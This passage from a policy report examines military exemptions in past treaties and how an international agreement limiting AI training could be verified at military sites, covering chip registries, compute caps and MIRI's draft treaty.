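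*National security and climate change* (2022) quotes Burkely Hermann, who edited the declassified papers, as concluding that the exemptions were narrower than the Pentagon, or critics of the agreement, would have liked. He disagrees with later accounts, which often call them a blanket exemption.

The concession did not win over the protocol's American opponents. Inter Press Service reported that a group including Frank Carlucci, a former defence secretary, thought it did not go far enough. Carlucci wrote that the treaty could have "a disastrous impact on force readiness". Advice to President Clinton in March 1998, published by the National Security Archive, favoured a further exemption in domestic policy, partly because it would weaken such criticism. The main disadvantage it mentions is that others would begin "special pleading" for their own exemptions.

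The United States signed the Kyoto Protocol but never ratified it. Months before the protocol was adopted, the Senate had voted 95–0 against any climate treaty that would seriously harm the American economy or set no limits for developing countries. The military exemption addressed neither objection, so even granting the Pentagon's full request would probably not have led to ratification. The other parties kept the exemption even though the United States, which had asked for it, did not join.

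### Voluntary reporting and what it leaves out

The 2015 Paris Agreement ended the automatic exemption but did not oblige countries to cut military emissions, according to Roll Call's *U.S. Military and Its Carbon Exemption* (2015). Scientific American adds that the agreement left reporting of these emissions voluntary. In *Accounting for the Uncounted* (2025), CEOBS, a British group that studies the environmental effects of war, considers the resulting data inadequate. A country can also include military fuel in a broader category without labelling it.

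Parkinson (2025), in *Military greenhouse gas emissions reporting*, found that only 37 of 70 leading countries reported any military data to the UN for 2023. The United States stopped reporting its military emissions in 2025. China's older figure includes civilian sources, while India and Saudi Arabia report nothing.

Even countries that report their military emissions to the UN leave a lot out. Parkinson compared the UN figures for the United States, Britain, Germany, Australia and Canada with their defence ministries' own figures. The ministries' figures were 95% higher on average, and the gap ranged from 12% for Australia to 254% for Canada, both in 2021. The American military's own figure was 39 million tonnes, while the figure reported to the UN, which excludes overseas operations, was 18 million.

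Scientists for Global Responsibility (2025), the campaign group that Parkinson directs, puts the military share of global emissions at 5.5%, with a range of 3.3% to 7.0%. The central estimate is 2,750 million tonnes for 2019, more than Russia's carbon footprint. The group extrapolated it from American, British and EU data, so it could be badly wrong for China or India. The estimate includes the supply chain, such as making the steel in a tank, but leaves out the effects of war, which can be large. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences cites an estimate of 230 million tonnes for Russia's war in Ukraine up to early 2025.

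Estimates of military supply-chain emissions are especially weak. Only Norway's armed forces publish a detailed figure, about 80% of their total carbon footprint. Parkinson suggests multiplying other countries' UN figures by 10 to 14 for a first approximation of their militaries' total footprints. Its accuracy depends heavily on whether other armed forces buy and operate roughly as Norway's do.

No study here shows that the exemption caused armies to burn more fuel, or that companies moved civilian emissions into the military to escape a limit. Such a move would be hard for an airline, which can't turn its flights into peacekeeping missions. The exemption mostly reduced the information available about military emissions, and that gap remained after the exemption ended. Parkinson argues that national security is no good reason to withhold the data, since some countries already publish it.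 He is probably right about annual totals, though an enemy could use detailed fuel records to work out where a fleet has been.

### Comparing the four

These four cases can't establish a general law, because they are a small selection of well-known agreements and differ in too many ways to isolate the effect of an exemption. For example, mines are cheap and most armies can do without them, while nearly every army needs fuel. The chemical and biological weapons conventions make the closest comparison, since both permit protective work. The chemical convention also sets a limit in tonnes that inspectors can check, but a similar limit would work less well for germs because they multiply. AI models resemble germs more than sarin in this respect, since anyone with a copy can duplicate them, though Fujimoto and Benz concede that no historical analogy fits AI perfectly.

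The table's second column includes exemptions based on purpose as well as military ones. The effect on participation is partly a judgment, because nobody knows which states would have joined an agreement with different terms.

| Agreement | Form of exemption | Participation gained | Harm or leakage observed | Later narrowed? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Protective work, with no set quantity | Probably some, from states with biodefence programmes | Cover for Soviet weapons work, though lack of inspection mattered more; doubts about American projects | No |
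| Chemical Weapons Convention | Protective work within one tonne; law enforcement | Probably some | About 130 hostages dead in Moscow | Yes, in 2021, for sedating aerosols |
| Mine Ban Treaty | American request refused; small stocks for training | None; the United States stayed out | Not from an exemption, but five members left and Ukraine claims a suspension | No |
| Kyoto Protocol | International transport fuel; UN Charter operations | None from the United States, which never ratified | Poor data; no known leakage | Partly: Paris ended the exemption but left reporting voluntary |

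## Verifying an AI agreement at military sites, and alternatives to full exemption

The Chemical Weapons Convention lets inspectors onto military bases because nobody could verify a ban that exempted them. A limit on AI training has the same problem, since even one exempt site would prevent inspectors from counting all of a state's chips. A state could build a large data centre in full view of satellites, call it military and lawfully refuse to say what the chips were doing.

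### Telling military AI from civilian AI

Vaynman and Volpe argue in *Dual Use Deception* that two variables explain why states manage to control some dual-use technologies and not others. The first is distinguishability, or how easily an observer can tell military use from civilian use. When the two uses are hard to tell apart, an agreement needs more intrusive monitoring. The second is integration, or how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. When it is widely used, an inspector who comes to check one weapon may learn about many others, so monitoring exposes more of a state's secrets.

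The two political scientists applied these variables to 24 military technologies. The table gives examples of each combination.

| | Easy to tell apart | Hard to tell apart |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Few uses | Best prospects: long-range ballistic missiles | Modest prospects, with intrusive inspections: nuclear technology |
| Many uses | Modest prospects, with limited inspections or none: warships, aircraft | "Dead zone": drones, cyber weapons, anti-satellite weapons |

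States tolerated nuclear inspections partly because inspecting a nuclear plant reveals little about the rest of a country's military. In 1967 West German officials worried that the Soviet Union would use inspectors to steal industrial secrets, but they mentioned no wider military risk. By contrast, inspections that might have verified a full ban on anti-satellite weapons would have disclosed too much. The Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that nobody could verify such a ban, because systems built for other missions could also attack satellites.

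Vaynman and Volpe place AI in a "dead zone" where they expect arms control to fail, even between governments that see a benefit in restraint. They argue that signs of military use would lie deep in a system's code, and that AI will be part of so many other systems that showing the code to a rival could expose those systems too.

Technology is probably not the whole explanation. War on the Rocks, a defence commentary site, applies the same theory to biology, where a fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological agents. But it notes that talks on inspecting for biological weapons failed partly for political reasons, including disputes over export controls.

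The forecast for AI also assumes that inspectors must tell military systems from civilian ones. If an agreement limited all large training runs, inspectors would need to know only how much computing a site did and whether it was training a model, not whether the model was for hospitals or for targeting. This would probably move AI out of the dead zone and closer to warships, as long as instruments could recognise training. A military exemption would bring back the hardest problem, which is telling military systems from civilian ones.

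### What a tenth of the chips could train

Suppose a country has a million AI chips and exempts 10% of them. Each chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100, and a training run uses 40% of that capacity. Together, the exempt chips would complete 100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second. A run of 10²⁶ operations, the size above which California's SB 53 applies, would take 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. If the country exempted only 1% of its chips, the same run would take about 290 days.

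An exemption that sounds small can therefore defeat a limit on training. A rival that knew about the exempt chips could not rule out a forbidden training run within a month, and would have to decide whether to assume one was under way.

The calculation does not show that an army would attempt such a run or succeed. The chips would have to work together over fast connections for weeks, and the army presumably bought them for other jobs. Developers also run experiments that use a lot of computing before the main run, and they need data and skilled engineers.

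Other factors make the figures too reassuring. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a level that takes 290 days to reach on the smaller exempt share would take about 32 days two years later on the same chips. An army could also copy an existing civilian model and train it further, which takes much less computing than training one from scratch.

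### Methods of checking

A chip registry is the simplest proposal. In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) suggest exploring a registry that gives each specialised AI chip a unique identifier and records who owns it. Scher and colleagues propose that governments update their registries every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. Few companies can make the most advanced chips, so tracking new chips looks feasible, though China is developing its own supply chain. Finding chips that have already been sold would be harder.

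A chip registry could cover classified sites, because counting chips reveals an army's computing capacity but not its software. No international chip registry appears to exist yet.

Records kept on chips could show how the chips had been used. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes that a chip's built-in software occasionally save a snapshot of a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The developer would keep enough information to prove which training run had produced the snapshot, and governments would track chip sales so that nobody could build up a large untracked stock. The design is meant to keep models and data confidential.

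An army would still have reason to worry, because a snapshot of a secret model is also secret, and monitoring software that a rival trusts could also let the rival spy. The technology isn't ready either. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that chips secure enough to resist a capable state would take two to five years to develop. By late 2025, they had seen no significant progress towards such chips.

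Inspectors inside a data centre could measure its electricity use, heat and network traffic without reading any files. With the methods of 2025, training a model requires much faster connections between chips than running it does. Inspectors could therefore insist on slow connections and check that nobody had replaced them. This is probably the most promising method for a classified site, because an army could run a secret model there but not train a large one. It would fail if developers learned to train well over slow connections, so Scher and colleagues would restrict research on that.

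Another proposal is to rerun a sample of the declared work to check that the declaration was true. For a military model, the army's code and data would have to be loaded onto the inspectors' equipment, which most armies would surely refuse to allow.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) also proposes security cameras, which could show whether anyone had removed chips or tampered with the monitoring equipment. In a room full of unrelated military computers, a camera would reveal too much about that other equipment. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends keeping AI data centres away from sensitive military installations and other kinds of computer. An army that did this could admit inspectors to the AI building without letting them near its other facilities.

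Intelligence gathering needs no permission, so it can also be used at classified sites, though it has limits. According to Scher and colleagues, a data centre with 100,000 H100s is hard to hide, and intelligence services can probably find one with 10,000. Scher and colleagues are unsure about 1,000 and think that finding fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. Analysts can use satellite images to find the building and estimate its size from its power supply and cooling, but the images don't show whether the chips inside are training anything.

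Whistleblowers' reports would be useful even if a state had split its AI work among many small sites. The draft agreement would protect whistleblowers from prosecution and offer them asylum. A defence ministry seems very unlikely to accept these protections for staff with top-secret clearances.

Most of these methods have nuclear precedents. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) finds that nuclear and AI agreements both involve protecting secrets, restricting governments as well as companies, and checking nationwide inventories of dual-use items. But nuclear inspectors have had decades of practice, while no inspector is known to have counted chips or measured power in a rival's military data centre. Those two methods rely on ordinary technology, whereas on-chip records are still being researched.

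Examining the model itself would not settle the matter. Fujimoto and Benz judge that methods for reading a neural network's inner workings are too immature to produce evidence that all experts would accept.

### Five alternatives

A government that wants to protect military secrets has choices between exempting its armed forces completely and opening everything to foreign inspectors.

| Alternative | What the state must reveal | How it could cheat |
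| --- | --- | --- |
| Common limits on development, freedom over use | Where its large groups of chips are, and whether they are training models | Hide chips, or improve an old model through many small runs |
| Equivalent duties under a cleared military inspector | Everything to its own inspector, almost nothing to rivals | Tell the inspector to approve, or quietly weaken the rules |
| A cap on exempt compute | The number and speed of its exempt chips, and its total stock | Understate the total, or secretly combine exempt sites |
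| Time-limited, declared withdrawal | How many chips leave monitoring, when, and for how long | Train a forbidden model while nobody is watching, and keep it |
| Managed access | The site's location, layout and power use, and some of its rooms | Move the work before inspectors arrive, or tamper with their instruments |

Under common limits, an army could adapt a permitted model for logistics or targeting, but could not train a larger model than anyone else is allowed to. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) is an early draft of a worldwide moratorium on dangerous development. The American and Soviet governments similarly applied the same 150-kiloton limit to nuclear explosions for any purpose. The main drawback of common limits is that they leave harmful uses to other rules. For example, an army could connect a permitted model to its nuclear warning system without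 breaking the limit.

A military inspector with a security clearance would address a different problem, the safety of an army's own systems. The inspector could work permanently on site, as two Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspectors do at each American commercial nuclear plant. This would suit a law such as the EU's AI Act, since no rival state relies on the Act to restrain European armies. It would do much less for a treaty, because a rival has no reason to believe an inspector who works for the other side. Schwab and colleagues found that governments often don't publish their defence rules on AI. Governments could at least publish the standards the inspector applies and how often systems fail them, without describing any system.

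A cap on exempt compute would have to be small. On the same assumptions as the chip calculation, about 8,000 exempt chips could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in a full year. If the agreement set its limit at 10²⁴ operations, about 80 chips could reach it in the same time. The cap would have to be set in operations per second, since newer chips are faster, and lowered as training methods improved.

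An army that gives AI tools to hundreds of thousands of staff might need far more than 8,000 chips just to run existing models. Negotiators could solve this by applying the cap only to chips with fast connections. The army could then have any number of slowly connected chips, provided inspectors could check the connections.

Temporarily withdrawing chips from monitoring resembles the rule for submarine fuel in paragraph 14 of the standard nuclear safeguards agreement, but chips come back without physical evidence of how they were used. The agreement would therefore have to limit chip-days outside monitoring, meaning the number of chips multiplied by the days they are withdrawn. A training run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 2.9 million chip-days, so withdrawing 10,000 chips for 30 days would allow only about a tenth of the run. But a developer can save a half-trained model and continue later,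 so the limit would have to cover all withdrawals combined. Announcing a withdrawal during a crisis could also alarm a rival more than saying nothing.

Managed access reveals the most to rivals, but earlier treaties offer ways to make it tolerable. Vaynman and Volpe describe how a 1990 treaty on conventional forces in Europe limited when and where inspectors could go, and how the INF Treaty ended missile inspections after a set period. An end date would work poorly for an AI agreement because a state could begin a forbidden training run the week after inspectors left, whereas the INF Treaty's inspectors had watched the superpowers destroy their missiles.

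These alternatives can work together. For example, an agreement could use common limits to define what is forbidden and managed access to check compliance. A cleared inspector could handle the testing and incident reports that rivals don't need to see.

### Civilian AI first

Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization that would exempt militaries at first. It would certify countries instead of companies, checking whether each country's regulators enforced agreed minimum standards on AI. Members could ban imports of products made with AI from uncertified countries and refuse to sell those countries advanced chips. They model the organization on bodies such as the International Civil Aviation Organization. National regulators would continue to deal with the companies, so a state with leading laboratories would not have to open them to foreign officials.

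They would begin with civilian AI because companies do most frontier development, so the serious risks should appear there first, and because states already have working models for regulating civilian industries together. They consider military arms control desirable but slow, and think civilian rules could test methods that governments might later apply to armies. Harack (2024), in *International governance of civilian AI via jurisdictional certification*, also observes that civilian AI appears to be in the lead. The accidents at commercial laboratories in 2026 support starting with civilian AI.

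The proposal describes civilian AI in two ways, which would exempt different amounts of AI from its rules. The first defines civilian AI as everything except AI "built under the direct authority of the state" for sensitive purposes such as military or intelligence work. A company's general-purpose model would then be civilian even if an army bought it. Under the second, whether AI is civilian depends on the context in which people use it, which could take the army's copy outside the rules. The first definition exempts less, but it would still exempt a model that a defence ministry trained for itself.

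Other countries would therefore learn nothing from a certificate about a ministry's own training runs. If the optional chip registry included military chips, it would at least show how large a secret run could be.

### MIRI's draft agreement

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that believes superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, could cause human extinction. Their draft agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, slightly less than some leading models of 2025 used. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Governments would have 120 days to bring every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth in 2025) into declared, monitored facilities. The draft would also restrict research that makes training more efficient.

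The agreement contains no general military exemption. Its limits bind each state as well as the companies under its control. Article VII allows data centres that are sensitive for national security to be checked differently, with more automated monitoring, less physical access for foreign inspectors and stricter security. According to the commentary, armies and intelligence agencies may want no monitoring at all, but someone must still verify that they are not training forbidden models. The commentary also acknowledges that other members could see special treatment as unfair.

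Under the draft agreement, a country suspected of hiding a secret site would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, much faster than under the Chemical Weapons Convention, but only if the agreement's Executive Council approved the inspection by consensus. The council's first members would be the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own base. Under the chemical convention, an inspection goes ahead unless that treaty's council votes to stop it. The veto might make the draft easier for the two governments to sign, but inspectors would have no guaranteed access in the cases that matter most.

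The other country could still respond to a refusal. The draft gives both countries their own verification programmes, and permits sanctions, sabotage and even military attacks on data centres as a last resort. Armed forces would therefore help enforce the agreement as well as being subject to it.

The choice between the two proposals depends on the source of the danger. If the main danger comes from companies over the next few years, the civilian-first plan covers most of it with much less political difficulty. If a single secret project could be catastrophic, as Scher and colleagues believe, an agreement that leaves out military laboratories fails at its main purpose.

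### Would the major powers refuse?

An obvious objection to a treaty like MIRI's draft is that the United States and China would reject it. Scher and colleagues accept that neither government was worried enough in mid-2025 to stop AI development. They reply that leaders who understood the danger would change their minds, since even a 10% chance of human extinction should be enough to persuade them. That could happen, but leaders would have to believe the estimate, and experts disagree about it. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* also says states will probably be less willing to accept costly verification for AI than for nuclear weapons, at least until the risks seem more pressing.

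Another reply is that membership would bring benefits. Under the draft, only members could buy AI chips from other members or keep large numbers of them without risking a response. This might persuade a country that imports all its chips, but would influence the United States less, since its companies design most AI chips.

Governments could also start with a smaller step. Scher and colleagues propose stages that begin with transparency and lead to the full agreement. Fujimoto and Benz suspect that it may be too early for AI arms control, and point to confidence-building measures, such as the planned US–China incident channel, which reduce risk through openness without setting limits. Vaynman and Volpe suggest restricting what states do with AI instead of what they possess. Rivals can often see the effects of an action without an inspection, but they can respond only after the damage is done.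 That delay may be acceptable for a reckless drone attack, but it is much less acceptable for a system that nobody can switch off.

Delay also makes verification harder. Scher and colleagues think large secret government AI facilities probably did not exist in 2025 but could appear as governments recognised the technology's importance. If a civilian agreement came first and left military chips uncounted for ten years, inspectors who then gained access would have no reliable starting figure. Asking armies to declare their total number of chips from the beginning would avoid this and reveal much less than an inspection.

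A government that rejected MIRI's draft might still accept one of the other arrangements. The risk of espionage is a strong reason to keep foreign inspectors out of a classified data centre, but it doesn't apply to inspectors from the state's own armed forces.
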